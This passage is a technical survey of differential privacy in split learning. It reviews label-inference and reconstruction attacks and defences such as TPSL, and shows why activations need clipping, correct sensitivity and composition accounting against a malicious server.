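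The activations reveal labels less reliably, because their clusters match the labels only as well as the model separates the classes. On CIFAR-100, clustering the activations after training recovered the labels of 81.4% of training images and 26.0% of test images.

Liu and Lyu then had the label holder train its part of the network with DP-SGD, at values of ε from 0.1 to 58.6. This did not protect the labels, as the attack became inaccurate only in cases where the model had also stopped working, such as ε below 1 on both CIFAR sets and Fashion-MNIST. As in the hijacking experiment, DP-SGD put noise on the label holder's weights, but the label holder still computed each outgoing gradient from the true label. In most cases, the attacker could therefore guess labels better than the trained network did.

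Yang and colleagues add noise to the outgoing gradient instead. Their method, transcript-private split learning (TPSL), is for two firms, such as one that knows the features of people who saw an advertisement and another that knows who clicked (the labels). In the U-shaped protocol, the client corresponds to the firm with the labels and the server to the firm with the features.

For each record, the label holder computes the gradient twice, as g₀ for label 0 and as g₁ for label 1. It then sends a point on the line through the two:

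g₀ + t · (g₁ − g₀).

In the Laplace version of the method, t is in effect the true label, 0 or 1, plus Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Changing the label shifts t by 1 regardless of gradient length, so the label holder doesn't need to clip the gradients. The noise makes each returned gradient (ε, 0)-differentially private with respect to the label. A discrete version sends the wrong gradient with some probability, which amounts to randomised response.

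A lemma gives the guarantee for a whole run: if the noise step is (ε, 0)-differentially private, then TPSL is (2ε, 0)-transcript differentially private, regardless of the number of records or batches. The factor of 2 arises because the label holder uses each label twice, once for the gradient it sends and once to update its own layers, and adds separate noise each time. The update needs noise even though it never leaves the label holder, because the gradients for later batches pass through the updated layers and would carry information from it.

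To prove the lemma, Yang and colleagues compare training runs on two datasets that differ in one label. Both runs have the same distribution before the batch with that label. In that batch, the two noised quantities each contribute a factor of at most e^ε. After that batch, the runs have the same distribution if their transcripts and updates so far agree. If the label holder instead adds noise once, at its last hidden layer, and computes both quantities from the result, the bound improves from 2ε to ε.

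This argument assumes that each record is used only once. For several passes through the data, Yang and colleagues have the label holder store and reuse the random number it drew for each record. Every later gradient then depends on the label only through the same noised value t, so repetition reveals nothing more about the label. They state the guarantee for an attacker who follows the protocol. With stored noise, the reasoning also holds for a server that returns arbitrary vectors, as long as the client uses the noised labels for all its updates, including those of its first layers. If the client drew fresh noise each time, a server could average the noise away.

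Yang and colleagues tested the method on Avazu, a large dataset of advertising clicks. They scored the attacks by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random positive record above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Without protection, an attacker who knew the label holder's weights scored 1.0000. At ε = 1 with Laplace noise, that score fell to 0.6961, while the AUC of the click prediction itself fell only from 0.7523 to 0.7416. At ε = 10, the attack scored 0.9622. Two attacks that did not use the weights scored about 0.58 at ε = 1. Yang and colleagues say these lower scores give a false sense of security, because the attack that used the weights did much better against the same noise.

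TPSL protects only labels. Its neighbouring datasets differ in one label, and it adds no noise to the vectors that carry information about the features. Yang and colleagues leave protecting the input features as an open question. In a U-shaped system, a client that quoted TPSL's ε as its guarantee would still be sending readable activations.

*Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on returned gradients that depend on private inputs as well as the label. The server processes public features first, and the user's device finishes the calculation with private ones such as gender or marital status. The attacker follows the protocol but knows the device's layers. It computes the gradient that each combination of private features and label would produce, then picks the combination whose gradient is closest to the returned one. On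 a census income dataset, this meant testing 840 combinations per record, which took 16.8 seconds. The attack recovered every label and nearly all the private features.

When the device flipped 10% of the labels, the attacker's accuracy on labels was 90%, and it recovered the features as well as before. Clipping the returned gradients and adding noise to them protected both the labels and the features. The attack's F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.998 to 0.365 for gender and from 0.988 to 0.112 for race, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

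The noise in that test, however, had a standard deviation of only 1% of the clipping limit C. If replacing a record moves the clipped gradient by a distance C, the average privacy loss by Balle and Wang's formula is 1/(2 × 0.01²), or 5,000. Qiu and colleagues report no ε for this defence, and any correct one would be far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Their attack depends on a nearly exact gradient match, which clipping alone disturbs. An attacker who clipped its candidate gradients in the same way might restore much of the attack's success.

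For language models, *The Art of Mixology* (2026) describes attacks that reconstruct text from activations (SIP) and from returned gradients (TAG and LAMP). It also describes DP-Forward, a defence that adds noise to the activations in the forward pass. If a client used DP-Forward but returned its gradients unchanged, the server could still try to reconstruct the text from the gradients.

### The same gap under encryption

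Encryption can hide the activations from the server completely, but the client may still reveal them through another message. *Split Ways* (2023) classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The client encrypts its activations z, the server applies a single linear layer to them, and the client decrypts the result a and computes the loss J. The client then sends back two unencrypted gradients, ∂J/∂a and ∂J/∂W, so that the server can keep its weights W unencrypted.

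For a linear layer, the second gradient is the first, ∂J/∂a, multiplied by the activations z. A server that can invert the first therefore recovers the activations without breaking the encryption. *Split Ways* acknowledges that sending both gradients leaks the activations, and Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023) carried out the attack in *Split Without a Leak*. Their server told the client to use batches of five, the number of heartbeat classes, which made ∂J/∂a a square matrix. The recovered activations closely resembled the real ones, and parts of them looked like the original heartbeats. Nguyen and colleagues describe their server as following the protocol, but the attack relied on its choice of batch size, so metadata is not always harmless.

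They fix this by having the client send only ∂J/∂a. The server computes its weight update in encrypted form and masks the updated weights, and the client decrypts them for the server. This stops the server from recovering the activations by that route but leaves the labels exposed. In this network a is the vector of final scores, so ∂J/∂a is Liu and Lyu's ŷ − y, whose one negative entry is at the true class. Khan and Michalas also note that label inference remains possible under homomorphic encryption.

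### Checking two recent systems

Wang and colleagues propose a splitfed system, PM-SFL. The client's weights stay frozen, and the client learns a probability of keeping each one. At every step it draws a random mask that switches some weights off, then runs its records through the remaining weights. The researchers claim in the abstract that the system provides privacy "without relying on explicit noise".

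The theorem about the activations nevertheless requires Laplace noise on them. The mask then lowers the resulting ε to

ln((1 − c^d) · e^ε + c^d),

where d is the number of weights and c, which is below 0.5, is the smallest probability with which the client may keep or drop a weight. For ten weights, c = 0.4 and ε = 1, this comes to about 0.99993. For a real network with many thousands of weights, c^d is practically zero and the mask contributes nothing measurable to the bound. Almost the whole guarantee comes from the Laplace noise, and the algorithm as Wang and colleagues list it has no step that adds any. They report 51.02% accuracy for PM-SFL on CIFAR-100, against 38.87% for a system with noise at ε = 0.1, and they present the difference as the benefit of avoiding noise. Without the noise, the theorem gives no ε for the activations.

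The other rows of the table also have gaps. By default, the client sends each label with its activations, and Wang and colleagues leave label protection to other methods. Instead of weights, the client uploads a random mask drawn from its learned probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that it should not upload the exact updates, because a server could use them to work back through the layers to the input when the batch has a single record. They offer two places to add Gaussian noise for the masks.

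One option follows DP-SGD, with clipping and noise at every local step. Wang and colleagues' formula takes the clipping limit as the most that one record can move the sum, which is right if a record is added or removed. If a record is replaced instead, the sum can move twice as far, so the noise must double. The formula also counts only the local steps within one communication round, but in the CIFAR-100 test a tenth of the clients took part in each of 1,000 rounds, so a typical client joined about 100. Wang and colleagues analyse the activations and the masks separately and give no combined figure, although PM-SFL is meant to let a single server receive both.

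*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) handles the activations better. The client limits how much one record can change them, measured by the sum of absolute differences, and adds Laplace noise scaled to that limit. This noise matches the message it covers, at least for a single release.

The system hides the labels with a secret code. The client replaces each true label with one of several pseudo-labels, so that "dog" might become 3, 8 or 14, and shuffles the numbering before training. Each pseudo-label belongs to a single true class, so a server that learns the class of one record marked 14 knows the class of every other record marked 14. The stated ε applies only to the noise on the activations, and no ε limits the chance that the server learns labels this way.

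## Enforce the sensitivity of the activations by clipping

Noise on the activations hides a record only if the noise is large compared with how far the record can move them. A malicious server can increase that distance by steering the client model, so the client has to limit it by clipping every activation vector before adding noise.

### Clip the whole vector, then add noise

Suppose a client trains LeNet-5, a small image network, on handwritten digits and cuts it after the first pooling layer, which shrinks each grid by keeping the largest of neighbouring values. In a common version of the network, the client then sends six 12 × 12 grids, or 864 numbers, for each image. The client wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one message and sets the maximum length C to 1. For each record x, it does the following.

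1. It computes the activations z = f(x), a vector of 864 numbers.
2. It clips z to length C, as DP-SGD does with gradients, by replacing it with z / max(1, ‖z‖/C).
3. It draws 864 independent values from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, adds them to the clipped vector and sends only the sum.

Replacing the record therefore changes the clipped vector by at most 2C, which is 2 here, whatever f has become. The classical formula then gives

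σ = 2 · √(2 ln(1.25/0.00001)) / 1 ≈ 9.7.

Balle and Wang's exact test confirms that 9.7 is enough and shows that about 7.5 would do. The examples below keep the larger figure.

Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) treat text the same way in *DP-Forward*. Their client turns a sequence of words into a matrix of activations, clips the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix to C, and adds Gaussian noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 2C. They prefer to rescale every matrix to a norm of exactly C, including those already below it. The signal and the noise then both scale with C, so the choice of C hardly matters. With clipping alone, raising C far above the usual norm adds noise without adding signal.

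The factor of 2 is easy to omit when copying from an analysis of DP-SGD, because some analyses don't need it. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) defines neighboring datasets by replacing a record, which bounds the sensitivity at 2C, while *SMA-DP* (2026) adds or removes a record, which bounds it at C. Only replacement makes sense for activations, because the server receives a separate vector for each record and would notice a missing one. If the client in the example used a sensitivity of 1 instead of 2, it would add half the required noise, and its actual ε would be about 1.6.

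A client can add less noise without weakening the privacy guarantee if its vectors have no negative entries, as they do after a ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Two such vectors of length at most 1 are at most √2 apart, which lowers σ from 9.7 to 6.9. The client must apply the ReLU itself, after every trainable layer.

Laplace noise needs a different measure of length, the sum of absolute values. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* clips this sum to a limit S and draws noise of scale 2S/ε. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (Mao, Xin and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the K largest activations, caps each at C and sets the rest to zero. Two such vectors may have their K entries in different places, so the sum of the absolute differences can reach 2KC. Both limits hold whatever the server does to the model, but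 Mao and colleagues' limit can be loose. Their experiments set C to 10 and K to half the number of features, which would give a sensitivity of 8,640 for 864 activations.

When a client clips parts of a vector separately, the limit on the length of the whole vector grows with the number of parts. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) clips the activations of each selected layer separately, so the sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of layers. Likewise, if the digit client clipped each of its six grids to length 1, the whole vector could have length up to √6, and replacing the record could change it by up to 2√6, or about 4.9.

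### What a steered model can still do

Suppose the server wants to know which of two images the client holds. It can train f throughout the run to map them to vectors as far apart as possible in opposite directions. Before clipping, the vectors may be thousands apart. After clipping, they are 2 apart, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 9.7 along the line that joins them. If both images are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess is right with probability Φ(d/2σ), where d is the distance between the vectors. Here that is Φ(0.103), or about 54%.

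The limit holds for every f, including one that the server designed after studying all earlier messages. In the set-up of Du and colleagues, the service provider gives users the layers they run, so a malicious provider could choose f without forging gradients. Their proof for a single release still holds because the sensitivity depends on the normalisation, not the layers. They chose this approach because attention, the main operation in language models, has no fixed limit on how much its output can change when its input changes slightly.

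The argument assumes that clipping is the last step before the noise and that it always works. Several details can undermine it:

- **Overflow.** A server can drive the weights so high that some records produce infinite or undefined values. Dividing an infinite value by an infinite length gives an undefined number, and adding noise leaves it undefined. The server would then know for certain which records triggered the overflow. The client should replace such values with zeros before it clips.
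- **A limit chosen from the data.** If the client sets C to the median length of its own activations, C itself reveals something about the records. It should fix C in advance or calculate it from public data.
- **A trainable scale.** Layer normalisation gives a record's activations a mean of zero and a variance of one, which also fixes their length, but it usually then multiplies them by weights that the training adjusts. The server can enlarge those weights, so the client still has to clip afterwards.
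- **A path around the noise.** Many networks add a layer's input back to its output. If such a connection jumps over the noise, the later layers see the unprotected input. Du and colleagues remove the connection when they add noise to the output of the first attention layer.

### SplitFed's noise layer

Designers have also set the sensitivity without clipping. In their splitfed system, Thapa and colleagues add Laplace noise to the output of one client layer and run the remaining client layers on the result. They took this noise layer from PixelDP, a defense against adversarial examples introduced in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018).

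PixelDP defends image classifiers against inputs that an attacker has slightly altered to cause a wrong label. It adds noise inside the classifier so that any two images within a small distance L give similar outputs. The noise grows with L and with the sensitivity of the layers before it, which is how much their output changes per unit change in the input. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) measures this kind of sensitivity for changes of size at most 1, and treats the resulting noise as separate from the noise that protects training data.

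In essence, Thapa and colleagues define the sensitivity as the largest ratio

Δ = ‖Aᵢ − Aⱼ‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are inputs and Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the layer's outputs for them. They then add Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε′, where ε′ is the privacy budget for the noise layer.

This noise gives a privacy loss of at most ε′ for inputs that are a distance of 1 apart. Replacing a record usually changes the input by much more than that. If pixels run from 0 to 1, two digit images that differ completely in 100 of their 784 pixels are 10 apart. Their outputs can then be 10Δ apart, and the privacy loss can reach 10ε′. A black image and a white image are 28 apart. With ε′ = 2, the loss can therefore reach 20 in the first case and 56 in the second.

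A malicious server can also make Δ larger. If the layer before the noise multiplies its input by a weight matrix, multiplying every weight by ten also multiplies Δ by ten. A client that calculated Δ at the start of training would then add a tenth of the noise it needs. PixelDP itself changes the layers before the noise to keep their sensitivity down, but Thapa and colleagues don't describe doing this.

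Recalculating Δ at every step would only partly help. The formula from Thapa and colleagues takes the maximum over pairs of records, so a client that applied it to its own data would get only an estimate, which a record outside the dataset might exceed. The scale of the noise would also depend on private data. Thapa and colleagues assume that servers follow the protocol, and they leave the detailed analysis and mathematical guarantees for this noise layer to future work.

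Wang and colleagues also define sensitivity through the model. Their single-layer theorem uses the largest change that the client's weights can produce between two inputs. Their system freezes those weights, so the server cannot enlarge them. A client that used the formula in ordinary split learning, where the weights change at every step, would lose that protection.

Thapa and colleagues measured the accuracy of AlexNet, an image network, on MNIST with five clients. They added the noise after the first layer and trained for 50 rounds.

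| Budget ε′ for the noise layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 40% |
| 1 | about 64% |
| 2 | about 73% |
| 5 | about 77% |
| No noise layer | about 78% |

The run in the last row still used a privacy measure, because every client trained its weights with DP-SGD at ε = 0.5. In a separate test with neither kind of noise and up to 200 rounds, the same network reached 96.9%. The table therefore shows how much accuracy is lost by adding the noise layer to DP-SGD. It does not show how much would be lost by hiding which record a client holds, since the noise was not scaled for that.

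A large loss of accuracy is not evidence that the noise provides a privacy guarantee. In *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) classified heartbeats from electrocardiograms and added Laplace noise to the activations. At a stated ε of 1, accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 50%. But they give no sensitivity for the activations, and their network uses a version of ReLU whose output has no upper or lower limit. Without clipping, no finite amount of noise could support the stated ε for every possible record.

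### One coordinate is not the vector

Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, limit each activation value separately. They use the classical Gaussian formula, with s for the sensitivity, and add independent noise to every element of the activations. In their tests of where in the network to add noise, they force each output into the range from 0 to 1 and call the result 1-sensitive.

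A single activation between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, but a vector of 864 such activations can change from all zeros to all ones, a distance of √864, or about 29.4. Protecting the vector therefore takes about 29.4 times as much noise as protecting one coordinate.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose s = 1, the stated ε is 2 and δ is 0.00001 (Pham and colleagues say only that δ is small). The formula then gives σ ≈ 2.4. A server that sees one noised coordinate and must guess whether the true value was 0 or 1 is right about 58% of the time. If it sees all 864 coordinates and must guess whether they were all 0 or all 1, it is wrong less than once in a billion guesses. By Balle and Wang's exact test, the ε for the whole vector is about 125.

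Real images seldom produce vectors that far apart. If the vectors of two images differed by 0.3 in every coordinate, they would be 8.8 apart and the server would guess correctly about 97% of the time. But a malicious server can push the vectors of real images towards the extremes by training f to give large positive values for one kind of digit and negative values for another, which clipping then turns into ones and zeros.

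The client could keep the range from 0 to 1 and raise σ to about 71, or it could clip the whole vector to length 1 and use σ ≈ 4.8. Clipping needs less noise but shrinks the signal. For example, a vector whose entries are all 0.3 has length 8.8, so clipping would reduce it to about a ninth of its size.

The same mistake affects comparisons between layers. Pham and colleagues added noise at different points in LeNet-5 and compared accuracy at equal stated ε. The table shows what a stated ε of 2 per number means for the whole vector, assuming the common version of the network and the same δ as above.

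| Where the client adds noise | Numbers per image | Largest change in the vector | ε for the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 784 | 28 | about 115 |
| First convolution | 3,456 | 59 | about 400 |
| First pooling layer | 864 | 29 | about 125 |
| Second convolution | 1,024 | 32 | about 145 |
| Second pooling layer | 256 | 16 | about 50 |

Pham and colleagues found that adding noise at a pooling layer lowered accuracy slightly more than adding it at the preceding convolution, which they attributed to the pooling layer's smaller output. But the pooling layer also had a much stronger guarantee for the whole image, so the two layers were not compared at equal privacy. They also compared accuracy with how well an attack could reconstruct the images, which does not depend on the stated ε. This comparison favoured noise in the later layers, but it tested only a server that followed the protocol.

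In a separate experiment with five clients on MNIST, Pham and colleagues used the same noise formula at ε = 2. Accuracy fell from 99.2% without noise to about 73% when every client added it. They do not mention limiting the range of the activations in that experiment. If s was 1 there too, a client that wanted ε = 2 for each whole image would need far more noise, and accuracy would fall further.

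*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* raises a similar doubt, even though its theorem covers the whole vector. At ε = 2, the theorem requires Laplace noise of scale S on every coordinate, where S is the largest total the coordinates can add up to. With 864 coordinates, the average coordinate would be at least 864 times smaller than the noise scale. Yet the paper reports that accuracy fell by at most 3% at that setting, and that at ε = 10 an attack still recovered CIFAR-10 images with a structural similarity of 0.38, against 0.50 without noise. Both results would be surprising under the theorem's noise, so the sensitivity used in the experiments is worth checking in the code.

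### One record can change another record's activations

So far, we have assumed that replacing a record changes only that record's own vector. This does not hold for some layers, such as batch normalisation, which is common in image networks. It subtracts the batch average from each activation and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so every output depends on every record in the batch.

If the client clips each vector after such a layer, each one still has length at most C, but replacing one record can change all of them. With a batch of B records, the whole message can change by up to 2C√B, which is 16 instead of 2 for B = 64 and C = 1. The digit client, with σ = 9.7, would report ε = 1 when the real value could be about 8. It would need eight times as much noise to keep ε at 1.

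Thapa and colleagues cut one of their networks, ResNet-18, directly after a batch normalisation layer and trained with batches of 1,024 records. They added no noise in those runs, but a designer who added it at that point would have to allow for a change of 64C. Layer normalisation is simpler because it uses only the values of a single record, and Du and colleagues' language model already has it.

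A record can also affect the vectors of other records through the weights of f, because the client computes each update to f from its raw records. Replacing a record in the first batch can therefore change every vector that the client sends afterwards.

A malicious server can exploit this by returning a large gradient for one record and zeros for the others, so that the update to f depends almost entirely on that record. In the worst case, each later vector then differs by 2C depending on the record. Over 10,000 later vectors, the total distance would be 2 · √10,000, or 200, and with σ = 9.7 the server could tell two candidate records apart with near certainty. The client would have clipped and noised every vector correctly, but its privacy accounting would have included only the messages about the record itself.

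The client can prevent this by freezing f. Du and colleagues say that the provider must freeze the layers before the noise to avoid access to the users' raw text. In their own experiments, however, they update those layers to improve accuracy, and count the privacy loss over repeated passes. In *Client-Cooperative Split Learning*, the client runs the data once through a pretrained encoder, adds noise, sends the result and takes no further part in the training. It never receives a gradient, so the trainers cannot influence its encoder.

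A client that wants to keep training f can add noise to the activations and use DP-SGD for the updates. Given the noised activations and weights from earlier steps, replacing a record changes only that record's activation vector and gradient, each by at most a known amount. The client must count the privacy loss from both the activations and the updates at every step.

### Noise on the input instead

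*Guarding the Middle* adds noise even earlier. In its system, KD-UFSL, several clients use the U-shaped protocol, and each adds Gaussian noise to its raw images before running them through its first layers. The activations are averaged across small groups of clients before the server's layers process them.

Adding noise to the image before it reaches f is a good defence against steering. The server can change f in any way, but f only ever receives the noised image. The updates to f also use only the noised image, so the original pixels cannot affect later vectors through those updates. The sensitivity depends on the image format, not the model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if each runs from 0 to 1, replacing the image can move the input by at most √3,072, or about 55.

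The researchers add too little noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the classical formula requires a standard deviation of about 270 on pixels with values from 0 to 1. They use 0.1 in the full system, and 0.2 and 0.3 in the versions with noise alone, and report no ε, δ or sensitivity for these settings. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average privacy loss between the two most different images is 55² / (2 · 0.1²), or more than 150,000.

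The description also leaves it unclear whether 0.1 is the variance or the standard deviation of the noise. The noise formula uses the variance σ² where it should use the standard deviation σ, and the results table labels as σ² the values that the text calls standard deviations. Even if 0.1 is the variance, the average privacy loss is more than 15,000.

The reconstruction tests are consistent with this calculation. They used a server that followed the protocol to attack ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and measured how similar the reconstructed images were to the originals.

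| Protection | Structural similarity (1 = identical) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.949 |
| Noise alone, at 0.2 | 0.922 |
| Averaging over groups of three clients | 0.752 |
| Both, with noise at 0.1 | 0.547 |

Noise alone barely affected the attack, while averaging did more. But averaging does not provide differential privacy, because the average contains no noise beyond what is already in the images. Anyone who knows the vectors of two clients in a group of three can calculate the third from the average. In this system, a separate parameter server does the averaging. It receives every client's vector, so it has to be trustworthy.

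## Count every round, including those the server asks for

Clipping and noise limit what one message can reveal. But a client that makes ten passes through its data sends ten versions of each record's activations, and between passes the server's gradients change the model that produces them. The privacy guarantee must cover the whole run and hold against a server that chooses what to send next after seeing the client's earlier messages.

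Differential privacy can account for an active observer, and the mathematics for this is older than split learning. The textbook example of an analyst reading a published count can leave the impression that the observer must be passive.

### An adversary that picks every question

*Boosting and Differential Privacy* (Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, 2010) describes an experiment that gives an adversary almost complete control. It is adapted from a security test for encryption, in which an attacker submits pairs of messages and tries to tell whether it is receiving encryptions of the left or the right ones. In the adapted version, someone secretly sets a bit b to 0 or 1. Each of k rounds then has two steps.

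1. The adversary chooses two neighbouring datasets, a mechanism from an agreed family (for example, all ε-differentially private mechanisms) and the mechanism's settings.
2. The adversary receives the mechanism's output on the first dataset if b is 0, and on the second if b is 1.

The adversary remembers every output and can use it in later choices. Its view consists of the k outputs and its own random choices. The family is differentially private under adaptive composition if, for every adversary, the views for b = 0 and b = 1 satisfy the privacy inequality. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose data is always in the first dataset and always replaced with junk in the second. If the inequality holds, the adversary can hardly tell whether Bob's data was ever used.

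A malicious server in split learning has less freedom than this adversary. The two datasets are the client's records before and after one image is replaced. In the mechanism, the client runs a record through f, clips the result and adds noise. The settings are the weights of f, which the server influences through its gradients, whereas the adversary in the experiment could choose them directly.

The client from the earlier example trains on handwritten digits, clips each activation vector to length 1 and adds noise with σ = 9.7. We assume for now that the server dictates f. The argument compares two runs against the same server, on datasets that differ in one image.

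1. If the messages so far are the same in both runs, a server with the same random choices reacts in the same way. It therefore sets the same f for the next step.
2. Under that f, the two images give clipped vectors at most 2 apart, however the server designed f.
3. With this noise, the privacy loss of the step is normally distributed with a mean of at most η = 2² / (2 · 9.7²), or 0.0213.
4. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its messages, each given the earlier ones. The privacy loss of the transcript is therefore the sum of the losses of the steps. The server's replies add nothing, because they are equally likely in both runs.

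The simplest way to total the losses is to add up the parameters, so that k releases at (ε, δ) give (kε, kδ). Dwork and colleagues proved a better bound for small ε. They showed that if the loss never exceeds ε in either direction, its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is roughly ε². The noise sometimes makes the wrong dataset look likelier, so the losses partly cancel. The total after k rounds is at most

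ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + k · ε(e^ε − 1),

at the price of a small extra δ′. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, this gives 5.9, while adding gives 10. The formula suits only small losses. For 100 releases at ε = 1 it gives about 220, and adding gives 100.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves the exact limit on total privacy loss over a sequence of mechanisms. It also constructs mechanisms that reach this limit even when the whole sequence is fixed in advance, so the worst case is no worse when an adversary adapts its choices along the way.

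Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, define interactive differential privacy for a mechanism that answers a series of messages. The mechanism satisfies the definition if the privacy inequality holds for the view of every adversary, with no limit on the adversary's computing power. They note that a protocol among several parties is private against a malicious coalition of all but one party exactly when each party's own behaviour satisfies this definition. With two parties, the privacy of the client's data depends only on the client's behaviour, so a proof of the guarantee needs no assumption about what the server runs.

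A server might also run several sessions with the client at once, for example two training jobs on the same scans, and use the client's responses in one to choose its queries in the other. Vadhan and Wang proved that this gives the adversary no advantage when δ is 0, but their bound for larger δ was weaker than the usual composition bound. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, proved that the usual bound holds for larger δ too. His result requires the mechanisms to run independently, so it does not directly cover two jobs that update the same client model.

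### What ten or a hundred passes cost

For Gaussian noise, the client can do better than add up values of ε, because it knows the whole distribution of the loss. Lyu shows that the averages η simply add up, even if an adversary interleaves its questions. This uses a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which describes a mechanism by one number, here η. A standard conversion then turns the total for k releases back into ε:

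ε = kη + 2√(kη · ln(1/δ)).

With η = 0.0213 and δ = 0.00001, one release gives ε = 0.02 + 0.99, or about 1. Ten releases give 0.21 + 3.13, or about 3.3, and a hundred give 2.1 + 9.9, or about 12. The first term grows in proportion to the number of releases, and the second grows only with its square root.

Balle and Wang's exact test gives slightly lower figures. A hundred releases with a distance of 2 each are equivalent to one release with a distance of 2 · √100 = 20, so the client can run the test with a distance of 20.

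| Times the client sends each image | Adding ε = 1 each time | Adding η | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 | 10.4 |

In the first column of results, δ also adds up, reaching 0.001 after a hundred releases. It stays at 0.00001 in the other two columns.

Releases are counted per image, and each pass through the data adds one because each image appears in only one batch. With 60,000 images in batches of 64, a pass takes 938 steps. Pasquini and colleagues' hijacking attack needed 1,000 iterations on unprotected MNIST, which is about one pass at that batch size. Gawron and Stubbings ran the attack for 100,000 iterations, or about 107 passes, which would bring the digit client to an ε of 12.5.

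To keep ε at 1 over a hundred passes, the client needs ten times as much noise as for a single release, so σ = 97 on every coordinate of a vector whose norm is at most 1. A client that sets σ for one release and then trains for a hundred passes still has a valid guarantee, but with ε = 12.

### The path through the client's weights

The argument above assumed that the server dictates f. In ordinary split learning, the server sends only a gradient, and the client uses its raw records to compute the update to f. Two runs whose data differ in one image can therefore exchange identical messages and still end up with different client models, so the first step of the argument fails.

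Dwork and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in the algorithm for which they developed their theorems. It answers a large set of queries over many rounds, adjusting a weight for each query according to how accurate the last answers were. Those weights depend on the private database, so the rounds are not separate mechanisms. They treated each round as if it recomputed the weights from the database and the outputs already released, and bounded how far one person's row could shift the result. The bound grows with the number of rounds because each row's influence accumulates.

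Split learning can be treated the same way, with each message as the output of a routine that retrains f from the start on the raw records, using the gradients the server has sent, and then processes the next batch. Composition still applies to this routine, but the noise has to cover everything that replacing a record can change, including f.

Suppose that a record in an earlier batch differs, and the client now sends a batch of 64 other records. In one run it uses f and in the other f′. Row i of the message is a clipped vector zᵢ in the first run and zᵢ′ in the second. Each has length at most 1, so

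‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖ ≤ ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zᵢ′‖ ≤ 2.

The distance between the two whole messages is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between rows:

√(64 · 2²) = 2 · √64 = 16.

The client set its noise for a distance of 2, and the average privacy loss grows with the square of the distance. The average loss from a later message is therefore 64 times what the client counted for releasing the record itself, although the record is not in that batch. This is the same figure as for batch normalisation, but here it applies to every later message. If the record was in the first batch of a pass over 60,000 images, the total distance by the end of the pass can be about 490. The average loss is then about 1,275, so the noise does not protect the record.

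That worst case requires a single update to turn the activations of all later records in a direction that depends on one image, and a real network might not respond so cleanly. No published attack on split learning appears to do this. That is weak reassurance, because a differential privacy guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has tried.

Yang and colleagues come closest to recognizing the problem. Their proof for label protection covers the weight updates as well as the messages, and they explain that adding noise to the updates lets them avoid a composition theorem, under which the total privacy loss would grow with the number of batches. Thapa and colleagues note that DP-SGD on the client's weights has some effect on the activations after the first round of training, but not enough to stop the leakage.

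A client can deal with the path in three ways.

The simplest option is to freeze f. The server then learns about a record only from that record's own activations, and the table above applies unchanged. The client could also let the server openly send it new weights at each step, as in the composition experiment. Those weights depend only on earlier messages, so they contain no information about raw records beyond what those messages already contain. It is therefore easier to bound what the server learns when it sets f directly than when the client updates f by applying the server's gradients to raw data.

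The client can instead train f with DP-SGD and count both losses, as if the server saw the weights after every step. If the noise on each sum of gradients is 9.7 times the clipping limit, the update adds as much η as the activations do, which doubles the total. The digit client's ε rises from 3.3 to 4.9 for ten passes, and from 12 to 18 for a hundred. This total already covers a server that receives the weights, as in splitfed learning. Larger batches make the noise on the gradients less harmful, because the sum grows while the noise stays the same, but they don't help the activations, which the client sends as one vector per record.

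The client can also protect its whole dataset as one unit. Neighbouring datasets then differ in all the records, so the noise has to allow for every row changing at every step, which already covers any effect of the weights. For the digit client, ε = 1 over a single pass would need a σ of about 2,400. Protecting the whole dataset suits a phone that holds a few records about its owner. With ten records and one pass, the total distance is 2 · √10, or about 6.3, and a σ of about 31 is enough for the same ε.

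| Remedy | Total change to allow for in one pass | ε over ten passes at σ = 9.7 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze f | 2 for each record | 3.3 | f cannot adapt to the task |
| DP-SGD on f, with both losses added | 2 in the activations, and 2 clipping limits in the gradient sum | 4.9 | Noise on the weights as well as the activations |
| Whole dataset as one unit | 490 | More than 10,000 | Usable only for very small datasets |

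### The client keeps the count

The server reports the validation error, so a malicious server can always claim that the model needs more training. It can also claim that a job crashed and ask the client to start again. If the number of rounds depends on these claims, ε does too. The client therefore has to fix its privacy budget before training and stop when the budget is used up.

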